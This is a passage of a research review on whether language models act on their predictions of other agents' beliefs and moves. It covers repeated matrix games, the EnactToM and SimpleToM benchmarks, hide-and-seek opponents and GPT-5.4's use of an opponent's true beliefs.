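Van Duijn and colleagues describe independent experiments with a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, while Llama-3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated. The results here fit that pattern. With the plain question, Llama-2 70B Chat had a regret of 3.025, not far from the 3.5 of a player who always cooperates, and Llama-3 had a regret of 0.996.

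Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 unforgiving because it never cooperated again with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. But the program would have cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, so defecting also earned GPT-4 the most. When the researchers mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3. That is better for the two players' combined score, but it increases GPT-4's regret.

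The Battle of the Sexes provides much clearer evidence. Both players get nothing if they fail to coordinate, so neither selfishness nor kindness explains why a model would keep failing to match a partner that always makes the same choice. However, the model always earned more by coordinating on J, so a preference for the letter could be mistaken for a preference for the points. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses the same payoffs of 10 and 7 but adds a version with the players' preferred options swapped, which separates the two explanations.

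### Where the gap nearly closed

Mistral Large 2, the strongest conventional model in the experiments, showed little gap between its predictions and its play in Rock, Paper, Scissors. When asked a plain question, it predicted 91.1% of moves correctly. Playing the best reply to each prediction would have given a regret of 0.133 per round, and the model's actual regret was 0.181. Over 100 rounds, the difference is about five points, compared with more than 90 for Llama-2 70B.

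In the Battle of the Sexes, Mistral Large 2 predicted 93.5% of moves correctly but had a regret of 1.955, when acting on its predictions would have given 0.575. When it was prompted to summarise the game and then reason step by step, its actual regret fell to 0.498 and the regret achievable from its predictions fell to 0.300. Whether the model had a gap between the two depended on the game and the prompt, so it is hard to treat the gap as a fixed property of the model.

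A small gap can also result from poor predictions. Llama-3's regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors was 0.444, close to the 0.414 it could have achieved using its predictions, but it predicted only 72.4% of the moves of a partner that never changed.

### A model that played better than it predicted

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was one of the first widely available models trained to reason at length before answering. Riemer and colleagues tested a smaller version that DeepSeek had trained to imitate it. Against partners with a single action, it played about as well as RMax:

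| Game | RMax regret | DeepSeek regret | DeepSeek's moves predicted | DeepSeek's regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | 0.083 | 0.074 | 63.7% | 0.544 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.211 | 0.126 | 97.2% | 0.233 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.086 | 0.121 | 83.1% | 0.360 |

The Rock, Paper, Scissors result is the reverse of the Llama-2 result. The model chose the right move nearly every time but got more than a third of its predictions wrong. It can't have been choosing its moves as best replies to those predictions, because it would then have lost about seven times as much.

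Riemer and colleagues call the result puzzling and wonder whether training a model to reason weakens its ability to predict. The wording of the prompt may be a simpler explanation. Their step-by-step version of the prediction question includes the instruction to "choose the best action". If DeepSeek got this wording, it may sometimes have answered with its own best move instead of its partner's next move. Against a partner who always plays Rock, that would be Paper, which counts as a wrong prediction. In the Battle of the Sexes, the model's best move is always the same as the partner's, so this mistake wouldn't affect accuracy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would matter only when the partner cooperates. DeepSeek's accuracy was highest in the Battle of the Sexes, lower in the Prisoner's Dilemma and lowest in Rock, Paper, Scissors, as this explanation predicts. It is still a guess, but someone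 should rule it out before concluding that reasoning models are bad at prediction.

Either way, the result supports the claim that a model can play better or worse than its prediction score suggests. A tester who saw only the 63.7% prediction score would have dismissed a model that played almost perfectly.

DeepSeek had an advantage over Llama-3 because it played with the real names of the actions, while the Llama-3 runs in the table above used letters. A name like "Rock" lets a model draw on what it has read about the game. In separate tests on Llama-3 and Mistral Large 2, real names often helped early in a game but hurt later, when the models should have been settling on the best response to their partner.

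### Partners that react

Besides partners with a single action, which are about as easy as partners can be, the researchers used partners in the style of *tit-for-tat*, a famous strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma that copies the other player's last move. In the Battle of the Sexes, the partner also copied the model's last move. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, it played the move that would have beaten the model's last one.

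That last partner is completely predictable. After the model plays Rock, the partner plays Paper, so the model should play Scissors. The partner then plays Rock, so the model should play Paper, and so on in a loop that wins every round. No language model found this loop. Their regrets ranged from 0.903 to 1.538, compared with 1.0 for random play and about 0.2 for RMax. DeepSeek had a regret of 0.906 and correctly predicted only 38.6% of the partner's moves, so its poor result, at least, wasn't a failure to use good predictions.

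The Battle of the Sexes is easier with a partner that copies, because the model can choose J, its favourite, every time and earn 10 points a round from the second round on. Mistral Large 2, with worked examples, had a regret of 0.032, and DeepSeek had 0.045, both far below RMax. But a player that ignored its partner could do as well by always choosing its favourite. DeepSeek's result is better evidence of adaptation than Mistral's because DeepSeek also did well with the single-action partners, half of which required it to give up its favourite.

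Adding a tit-for-tat partner likewise makes the Prisoner's Dilemma a better test of adaptation. Always defecting gives no regret with a single-action partner but does badly with a partner that retaliates, so a player needs to behave differently with the two. RMax did this, with regrets of 0.086 and 0.248 respectively. Llama-3 did not, and with the plain question its regret against tit-for-tat was 2.770, close to the 2.97 from always defecting.

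One figure from these runs can't be right. Riemer and colleagues report a regret of 4.789 per round for DeepSeek against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the partner starts by cooperating. The best plan is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, when the partner has no chance to retaliate:

$$99 \times 8 + 10 = 802$$

The worst possible total is 500. One way to get it is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 10 and 0 in turn:

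$$50 \times 10 + 50 \times 0 = 500$$

The largest possible regret per round is therefore

$$\frac{802 - 500}{100} = 3.02$$

If the partner starts by defecting, the limit is 2.99. The printed number may be a misprint, or the researchers may have used different payoffs in that run. DeepSeek may still have played badly, but we can't tell how badly from this figure.

### Would fine-tuning solve the problem?

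An obvious objection is that a language model doesn't need to learn these games from a prompt, because a developer could fine-tune it by rewarding good moves. Riemer and colleagues agree that this would easily work for games this small, since even a simple table-based method can learn them.

They reply that the experiments still show that a model can predict well but play badly, and that their argument depends only on this. They also say that training separate weights for each user is expensive and that it is hard to keep training a model reliably. They leave the comparison with cheaper methods, such as training a small set of extra weights for each person, for later work.

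A better version of the objection is that a developer could train the model once, on many different partners, so that it learns how to adapt within a conversation. Every user could then share the same weights. The replies about cost are much weaker against this version. But the developer would still have to show that the model adapts to people unlike its training partners, which would require the kind of test that Riemer and colleagues are asking for.

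### The same kinds of game in 2026

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun of Rock, Paper, Scissors with stronger models, and its result was very different. The researchers had four models from 2025 play 300-round games against 15 programs, and compared them with 411 people who had played the same programs in an earlier experiment. A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

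Some of the programs follow a fixed rule 90% of the time and don't learn. One of them usually plays whatever beats the opponent's last move, which makes it a noisy version of the tit-for-tat partner that no model in the 2025 experiments could beat. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against the rule-following programs and got close to the best possible win rate sooner. They did no better than roughly chance only against the most complex rule, and people did no better against it. All the players found it harder to beat the programs that learn from their opponent's moves.

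The fourth model, OpenAI's smaller open-weight GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't use a long history, and Riemer and colleagues gave a similar explanation for Llama-3.

These results resolve the practical worry about Rock, Paper, Scissors, at least for the best models of 2025. They don't settle whether those models act on their predictions, because they compare win rates rather than what the models said their opponents would do next. Sobotka and colleagues asked for such predictions in repeated games with randomly generated payoffs and an opponent whose habits never changed. When each player had two actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini would have earned more by playing the best response to its stated prediction in only 8.5% of games. With three actions, the figure rose to 28.1%.

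## Do newer models act on the beliefs they can report?

In simple repeated games, every player can see everything that happens. Real teammates often know different things, so an agent has to work out who lacks which fact and act on that. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on household tasks of this kind and reported a very large gap between knowing and doing. On the harder half of the test, no model completed any task in all three of its attempts, yet the models averaged 45.0% on questions about what their partners knew. The failures are real, but they are much weaker evidence of such a gap than they appear to be from these two numbers.

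### The picture frame and the wrong cabinet

Each EnactToM task puts two to four agents, usually three, in a simulated 3D home. The agents can't enter every room, each can send only a few messages, and each starts with private facts, which the researchers call secrets. In one task, a picture frame has to end up on the right kitchen cabinet:

- Agent 0 knows that the right one is cabinet 43, but may not enter the kitchen.
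- Agent 1 knows that the frame is on a stool in the closet, but may not enter the closet.
- Agent 2 can enter both rooms, but doesn't know where the frame is or where it should go.

Agent 0 should have told someone about cabinet 43 straight away, but it spent the first 15 turns on other jobs. On turn 5, agent 1 guessed and told agent 2 to use cabinet 40, and on turn 10 agent 2 put the frame there. Agent 0 didn't mention cabinet 43 until turn 16, when the run was almost over.

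Half of the 300 tasks are purely cooperative, like this one. In the other half, agents also have private goals, which compete with the shared goal for turns and messages.

### How the tasks are made

An AI coding agent writes the tasks. It begins with a formal goal, such as this one:

$$\text{on}(\text{bowl}, \text{table}) \;\land\; \text{open}(\text{cabinet}) \;\land\; K_0\big(K_1(\text{on}(\text{bowl}, \text{table}))\big)$$

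$K_1(\ldots)$ means that agent 1 knows the statement in brackets, either from seeing it or from a message. The last part of the goal means that agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows the bowl is on the table. Only the physical parts, here the conditions on the bowl and the cabinet, count towards success. The knowledge parts become belief probes, which the agents answer after the run. In one probe, an agent has to predict what agent 2 would report about whether cabinet 31 is open.

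Each task then has to pass several checks. A planning program looks for a series of actions and messages that reaches the goal, with each message using up some of the sender's allowance. Two language models also grade the task on eight criteria, such as whether it needs every agent and whether the secrets reveal the strategy. When the researchers relaxed the rule about secrets to allow advice on whom to ask and what to pass on, average success rose from 26.7% to 43.5%.

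There is also a control run in which every agent gets everyone's secrets. If the agents still fail, the problem is probably with finding or moving things, and the coding agent has to revise the task or start again. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information.

The control makes it unlikely that a model fails one of the remaining tasks only because it can't perform an action such as opening a fridge. But sharing all the secrets also removes most of the need to send messages. A model could know what its partner is missing and still fail because it ran out of turns or took too long to plan. The researchers partly allow for this by giving agents twice as many turns and messages in the scored runs.

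### The scores

Each model attempted each task three times. The table shows the average success rate per run, in percent:

| Model | Standard tasks | Standard probes | Hard tasks | Hard probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
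| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| **Average** | **18.7** | **19.1** | **5.2** | **45.0** |

The last three models have some missing runs, which count as failures. All seven models date from May 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since.

The headline comparison of 0.0% with 45.0% mixes two measures. The 0.0% is the share of hard tasks that a model completed in all three runs, while the 45.0% is the average probe score per run. The gap is still large when the measures match. Per run, the models completed 3.3% to 8.3% of the hard tasks, or 5.2% on average, compared with the 45.0% probe score. If probe answers also had to be correct in all three runs, the average probe score would be 16.4%, compared with 0.0% for task completion.

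The zero for three successes in a row adds little to the low average, because a model with a 5% chance of success per run would achieve that on only about one in 8,000 tasks. Juneja and colleagues also describe 150 tasks in each half of the test, but their percentages and margins of error fit 40. If that is right, the seven models had a total of 44 successful runs on the hard tasks, and only two of those runs repeated a model's earlier success on the same task. The successes do look like luck, as Juneja and colleagues suggest.

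### What went wrong in 40 failed runs

The researchers read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In seven, an agent held a fact a partner needed and shared it only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess, as with the cabinet. In eight, an agent did its own job but never made sure the right teammate knew. In four, an agent wasted scarce messages. One agent tried twice to reach a teammate it couldn't contact, and sent the teammate it could reach something less important than the fact everyone needed. The rest seem to involve agents mishandling their private goals or asking partners to do impossible things, such as working in a room they couldn't enter.

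The audit is a useful list of things to fix, but some of the items may not be failures to use a belief. An agent that keeps messaging someone it can't reach has lost track of its own situation rather than its partner's mental state. In one of the "never told anyone" cases, an agent opened a fridge, as the shared goal required, and didn't mention it. Success depends only on the state of the house, so this silence could have caused the run to fail only if a teammate needed to know about the fridge in order to act.

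In another run, the shared goal was to have the fridge open, but two agents had a private goal of keeping it closed, and both announced this in their first messages. The audit counts this as a failure because it lets the other agents block them, though many people would call it honest and want an assistant to do the same. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark built from the failures of teams of language models, is more cautious. It treats only some coordination failures as theory of mind failures, because others come from bad protocols or poor use of tools.

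### Did the models know and fail to act?

Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use it. For several reasons, the scores may not support that conclusion.

The biggest problem with this comparison is how the tasks were selected. The coding agent works from example tasks, and models had already failed 80% of the examples behind the standard tasks and 90% of those behind the hard ones. The pipeline then keeps a new task only if a model fails it with the secrets private and completes it with the secrets shared. Both steps lower the task scores, but nothing similar lowers the probe scores. The paper describes this method openly, and it makes sense for a benchmark that is meant to stay difficult as models improve. But the size of the gap on the hard tasks may mostly reflect how well the pipeline finds tasks that models fail.

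On the standard tasks, where this pressure is a little weaker, the average gap disappears. Four of the seven models, including both Gemini models, did better on the tasks than on the probes. Only o3 and GPT-5.4-mini show the expected pattern. Every model also did better on the probes that came with the hard tasks than on those that came with the standard tasks, and the average more than doubled. The models were the same, so the probes for the hard tasks were probably easier. If probe difficulty can vary that much, the raw difference between a probe score and a task score doesn't mean much.

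Another problem is that the agents answer the probes at the end, after they have read every message. Agent 0 might then correctly report that agent 2 believed the frame belonged on cabinet 40. That wouldn't show that agent 0 realised on turn 1, when it needed to speak up, that its partners didn't know the right cabinet.

Finally, a task usually needs several things to go right. Suppose a model always acts on its beliefs, has a 45% chance of being right about each one, and needs three correct beliefs to finish a task. If its mistakes are unrelated, it will finish

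$$0.45^3 \approx 0.09$$

or about 9% of tasks. With four beliefs, the figure falls to about 4%. Real mistakes would be related to some extent, so the true figures would be higher. Still, even a model with no gap at all between knowing and doing could get scores a lot like these.

Riemer and colleagues dealt with this problem in their matrix games by calculating what a model would have earned if it had acted on its predictions. A household version could pause the run just before a decision, ask the agent what its partner knows, and check whether its next action fits the answer.

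### Were the partners new?

Juneja and colleagues don't state which model controls the other agents. They give each model one score for the whole team's result, so one model most likely controls every agent. If so, the agent that kept quiet about cabinet 43 and the agent that guessed cabinet 40 were the same model, and a model that worked well with copies of itself might still do badly with other partners.

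Partners in EnactToM, whoever they are, have little chance to show habits, because a run lasts about 19 turns on average and includes only a few messages. Agents differ mainly in which rooms they can enter and which secrets they hold. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can track what its partners know, which is a large part of working with a stranger, but not whether it can learn how a particular partner behaves.

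### Mary and the mouldy crisps

A cleaner comparison comes from Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, who asked different questions about the same very short stories. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
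- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

There are 1,147 stories. Language models wrote 3,600, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid. The revised version of the paper includes results for GPT-5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would get 50%:

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
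|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 nearly always correctly reported what a character didn't know, such as that Mary was unaware of the mould. On the behaviour question, though, it predicted in about a third of the stories that the character would act as if they knew. It scored below chance on the judgment question. Unlike the behaviour question, that one is a little ambiguous, because "reasonable" could describe either Mary's decision to buy the crisps or the outcome, which was bad because they were mouldy.

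Gu and colleagues then tried to close the gap for three of the older models. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state helped very little, and telling the models to think step by step gave mixed results. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying her toolbox, which has a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned through the story in order and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, but its reasoning never addressed how the neighbour could know about the snake.

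Reminding the model of its own answer to the awareness question worked much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its judgment score from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o's behaviour score rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, but its judgment score reached only 42.2%.

All three questions are static and test literal theory of mind, so SimpleToM measures the gap between a belief and a prediction that depends on it, not between a prediction and an action. This gap still matters for action, because an agent that can report that its partner hasn't seen the mould, but predicts that the partner will avoid the crisps, has no reason to warn them.

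### Three explanations

Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible reasons why a model might report a belief correctly and then behave as if it didn't hold it:

- The underlying ability is missing, and the correct reports come from something shallower.
- The ability is there, but nothing in the situation prompts the model to use it.
- The model represents the partner's belief internally, but this has no effect on how it chooses an action.

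Language models seem to have at least some ability to track beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues on two small models, in which simple classifiers could read both what a character believed and what was really true from the models' internal activity. Changing that activity also changed the models' answers, including on theory of mind tasks that the classifiers hadn't been trained on. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) traces how Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, solves false-belief stories. One group of components tracks whether a representation still matches the current state of the world, and another retrieves the answer. The same pattern appears when the story is about an out-of-date photograph instead of a person, so the model seems to track false beliefs using a general method for noticing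 that something is out of date.

Both experiments tested fairly small models on questions about simple stories. A model could have this ability and still fail to follow three layers of who knows what, or to work out a stranger's habits. DeepSeek, for instance, mostly failed to predict the reactive partner in Rock, Paper, Scissors, so it had no accurate prediction to act on.

The idea that the ability needs a prompt has better support. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide theory of mind into two steps. A person, or a model, has to decide whether to reason about other minds and how deeply, and then has to do the reasoning correctly. They write the second step as

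$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{DoM}(k)), X)$$

where $X$ is the situation, $Y$ is the thing to work out, and $k$ is the chosen "depth of mentalizing". At depth −1 an agent considers only its own plans. At depth 0 it also considers what its partner will do, and at depth 1 it considers what the partner expects of it. More depth isn't always better, because it takes effort and can make an agent suspicious of a partner who only wants to help.

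Wagner and colleagues argue that ordinary tests don't require models to decide how many layers of belief to consider. To check, they asked models how many layers were involved in each of 100 questions from FANToM and 100 from HiToM, two theory of mind benchmarks. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, was right 92% of the time on FANToM and 100% of the time on HiToM. It did just as well without seeing the stories, so the wording of the questions was enough. For example, a model can see from the question "Where does John think Mary will look?" that it needs to consider what John thinks about Mary's thinking.

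Nobody asks an agent in a household task what its partner knows. For 15 turns, agent 0 behaved as if it were at depth −1. If someone had asked on turn 1 whether agent 1 knew the right cabinet, agent 0 might well have said no and sent the message. Such an effect of being asked would also explain why reminders worked so well in SimpleToM, why GPT-4 began to alternate once it had to predict its partner's move first, and why EnactToM's success rate rose when the secrets included advice on what to pass on. The EnactToM result is weaker evidence, because the agents may just have followed instructions.

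People have the same trouble to some degree. Juneja and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which adults with full access to a partner's point of view still tended to interpret things from their own.

The remaining explanation, that models don't use the belief when choosing an action, fits some of the older results best. Mixtral played Rock, Paper, Scissors badly even with its own, usually correct, prediction in the prompt, and GPT-4o stayed below chance on the judgment question even with the reminder. Neither model needed help thinking about the other person's mind. But both may simply have failed to reason from a stated fact to a conclusion, which newer models do much better. In the simplest games that Sobotka and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 mini rarely lost anything by departing from its stated prediction. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, by Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues,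 found that GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of tasks that required giving another character a particular belief by moving objects and directing people. It was the only one of six models to beat the human participants.

For recent models, a missing prompt looks like the best of the three explanations, but the evidence is indirect. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment that would settle the question. A model would play a game that depends on what others know, such as Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. During play, without asking about beliefs, researchers would alter the model's internal representation of what a partner believes. If its next move changed to match, the representation was guiding its actions. If only its later answers about the partner changed, the representation wasn't connected to its actions. If researchers could find no such representation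 until someone asked about the partner's beliefs, the model hadn't been tracking them. As far as van Duijn and colleagues knew in October 2026, nobody had tried the experiment.

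## Does playing well show that a model understands its partner?

A model can also play well with little idea of what its partner believes. Hu and colleagues compare this to a program that answers multiplication problems from a table and adds a new entry whenever it gets one wrong. Its score keeps rising, but it never learns to multiply, so it will fail on any pair of numbers that isn't in the table.

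Whether this matters depends on what theory of mind is. Riemer and colleagues treat it as a kind of behaviour, whatever goes on inside. Hu and colleagues think tests should examine the computation behind the answers. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) say more specifically that a theory of mind has to be a theory, meaning a single causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions.

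### Fruit and films

Such a model should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way. It should also be abstract enough to work in very different settings, and consistent whether it is used to predict actions or explain them. It doesn't have to match the one people use.

In the first test, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about what each one contains, and he likes one or both fruits. Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o which one he would open, for all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. Its answers agreed best with a rule-based program that weighs beliefs, desires and effort roughly as people do. The test is fairly easy, because that program picks the nearby box 85% of the time.

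The second test moves the same problem to a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, each is action, romance or both, and waiting takes the place of walking. Every fruit question has a matching film question, so a model with one general theory should answer both sets in the same way. The table shows how well GPT-4o's answers to one set predicted its answers to the other, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

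| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What the character believes | 0.78 |
| What the character wants | 0.18 |
| What the character believes and wants | 0.39 |

The two sets don't match perfectly, though. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of a film. They might sensibly wait for the pure action film instead. This affects 2 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, while only 4 of the 27 call for a walk to the basket. A perfect reasoner who noticed the difference would choose the later film in 6 cases, including the same 4, and would get a correlation of

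$$\frac{\frac{4}{27} - \frac{4}{27}\cdot\frac{6}{27}}{\sqrt{\frac{4}{27}\cdot\frac{23}{27}\cdot\frac{6}{27}\cdot\frac{21}{27}}} \approx 0.78$$

instead of 1. GPT-4o's 0.48 for actions is still well below that, but the shortfall is smaller than it looks.

The last test checks for consistency. GPT-4o reads what the character did and infers, say, that he likes apples. The researchers then look up what GPT-4o had predicted a character with that preference would do. If it had predicted a different action, its explanation doesn't account for what the character did. GPT-4o fell short in both settings, even on a lenient version that accepted any explanation leading to the right action.

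Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill doesn't come from a theory of mind. Their conclusion is fairly convincing for GPT-4o, but they tested only the May 2024 version and no other models. They expect other models to do similarly, but that is a guess, and models that reason at length before answering might do much better.

### Opponents that model the player

There is very little to understand about a partner that always plays Rock. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, point out that your beliefs matter to me only if your actions can affect me. If they can, I may need to think about what you believe, including about me. Their model describes players who reason about beliefs to different depths, and other researchers have used it to build computer opponents.

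Hide-and-seek is the usual game. Suppose the program hides behind a wall or a tree, and the player has to guess which.

- A *level-0* program tracks how often the player has been looking in each place. If the player mostly looks behind the wall, it hides behind the tree.
- A *level-1* program treats the player as a level-0 learner. If it has mostly been hiding behind the tree, it calculates that such a player will now look there, so it hides behind the wall.
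- A *level-2* program allows for a player who is reasoning at level 1, and calculates what that player would do. It also keeps estimating which level the player is really using.

The best way to beat one of these programs is to reason one level higher, but the game itself doesn't force a player to think about a mind. In *Reading wild minds*, a 2017 experiment, seven species of primate played against level-0 and level-1 programs and had to guess which hand held a piece of fruit. People in *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism* played against the same kinds of program, sometimes as hide-and-seek and sometimes as a choice between two slot machines.

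GPT-5 is very good at games of this kind. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had it play 40-round games of Rock, Paper, Scissors against programs of levels 0, 1 and 2. It outscored people at every level. Against higher-level opponents, GPT-5 did better, people did slightly worse, and a DeepSeek model did much worse. The comparison with people favors GPT-5 a little, because its prompt listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and answer within three seconds.

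This looks like understanding, and Sohail and colleagues tried to check by fitting several mathematical models of human reasoning to the moves. The best fit for GPT-5 was a model in which a player reasons about the opponent in layers. But a more complicated model fitted about equally well before they penalised it for complexity. Players who seemed to reason at the right level more often didn't score clearly higher. The researchers accept that a good fit doesn't reveal how GPT-5 chooses its moves.

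Wang and colleagues ran into the same limit. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to find short programs that imitate each player. The program imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps a more detailed record of its opponent than the program imitating people does, but the researchers warn that these programs may not describe what actually causes the players' behaviour.

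### Earning more with bad predictions

Another game in Sohail and colleagues' experiments shows how a model can play better without understanding its opponent any better. The model plays an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, and a program plays the employer, who decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when it doesn't.

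With a plain prompt, the DeepSeek model shirked almost 99% of the time, a pattern that is very easy for an employer to learn. When the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average payoff per round rose from 0.36 to 0.50, compared with 0.55 for people. Yet its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned much more when it predicted first, though its predictions were wrong more often than right.

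The most likely explanation is that making predictions led the models to vary their moves. The DeepSeek model had hardly ever changed its choice between rounds, but once it made predictions it did so about 39% of the time, so the employer could no longer count on it to shirk. A tester who looked only at the payoffs might easily have concluded that the prompt had improved the model's theory of mind.

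### Hide-and-seek with known beliefs

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) avoids some of this guesswork by using opponents whose beliefs can be read directly. In each round, the model and its opponent, a program, each choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker gets +1 if the places match and −1 if they don't, and the hider gets the opposite. A match lasts 50 rounds, and each main comparison uses 20 matches. A player who chooses by coin toss averages 0.

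In round $t$, the program chooses place 1 with probability $q_t$, and $b_t$ is its estimate of the probability that the model will choose place 1. If a hiding program has $b_t = 0.8$, it predicts that the model will look in place 1, so it will probably hide in place 2 and $q_t$ will be low.

The researchers measured how many points the model won in live play, how accurately it forecast $q_t$ from recorded matches, and how much it improved when they gave it information that players normally can't see. Points can't replace the other two measures. With only two places, a seeker who forecasts 95% makes the same move as one who correctly forecasts 55%, so a model with bad forecasts can win as many points as one with accurate forecasts.

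Against the level-2 program, larger models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family did not play better. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged −4.9 points per match as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter model averaged −13.0 and −16.1. A score of −16.1 means winning about 34% of rounds. Choosing moves by coin toss would have done better, so the program had evidently found patterns in the models' moves.

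This also makes improvements hard to interpret. Xie and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version on recorded matches with the best move marked. Against the level-2 program, its average score rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. Both final scores are close to 0, so the model may have learned little more than how to be unpredictable. They also trained a version that writes down the opponent's type and next move before choosing its own. It improved in both roles too, but in a check on six short matches, its forecasts were less accurate than answering 50% every time.

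### What happens without the description?

To test forecasting properly, the researchers trained another copy of the 7-billion model to predict $q_t$ itself. They scored it by the average squared error, where $\hat{q}_t$ is the forecast and $N$ is the number of forecasts:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t} (\hat{q}_t - q_t)^2$$

During training, the prompt always described the opponent, including its level, its settings and the starting values of the numbers it stores. Over 540 forecasts from 60 new matches, the model's error was 0.012 with that description and 0.052 without it. Its typical miss grew from roughly 11 percentage points to 23. For comparison, always answering 50% gave an error of 0.059 in an earlier set of similar matches.

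So the model could forecast well when it knew what kind of opponent it faced, but not when it had to work that out from the opponent's moves. Part of the increase in error may have occurred because the model had never practised on prompts without the description. The researchers tested this by training two copies further, one with the description always present and one with it missing half the time. Without the description, the second copy's error was 0.034, compared with 0.049 for the first. The second copy improved against level-1 and level-2 programs but got worse against level 0. Practice clearly reduced the overall error, but much of the gap remained.

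Another trained version shows that the consistency Muchovej and colleagues look for isn't enough by itself, because a model can reason consistently from wrong forecasts about its opponent. This version gave a forecast, a predicted move, a best reply and a final choice, and each step followed from the one before at least 99% of the time. But its forecasts were worse than answering 50% every time, with an error of 0.117 compared with 0.078.

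### Telling GPT-5.4 what its opponent believes

The most striking result comes from GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. Xie and colleagues showed it recorded matches and asked it to forecast the opponent's next move and choose its own. In one version, the prompt included GPT-5.4's own estimate of what the opponent believed, and in another, it included the opponent's true belief, $b_t$:

| | With its own estimate | With the true belief |
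|---|---|---|
| Best action chosen | 36 of 54 (66.7%) | 52 of 54 (96.3%) |
| Forecast error | 0.043 | 0.015 |

The 54 decisions come from just six matches, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger test. The improvement held up when the researchers resampled whole matches to account for this. With the true belief, GPT-5.4 lost about 0.19 fewer points per decision to bad choices (95% interval 0.11 to 0.27). It did much worse with beliefs taken from other matches, so the content of the belief mattered, not just the presence of an extra number.

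These were recorded matches, so GPT-5.4's choices couldn't affect what the opponent did next. Using the opponent's belief is also easy. If a hider expects the seeker to look behind the wall, the seeker should look behind the tree. Still, Llama-3 often failed at something even easier in Riemer and colleagues' experiments, when the prompt gave it the partner's actual next move. GPT-5.4 seems able to use the opponent's belief, at least in a game this simple, but working out that belief is harder.

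Asking the model about its opponent's belief didn't fix this. In a larger test with 24 matches, GPT-5.4's reports of the belief had an error of 0.027, while answering 50% every time would have had an error of 0.013. Having to report the belief didn't reliably improve its forecasts of the next move either. In the household tasks, the relevant facts were in the agent's instructions, and asking what its partner knew might have led it to speak up in time, but in these matches GPT-5.4 had to infer the relevant facts from at most nine earlier rounds.

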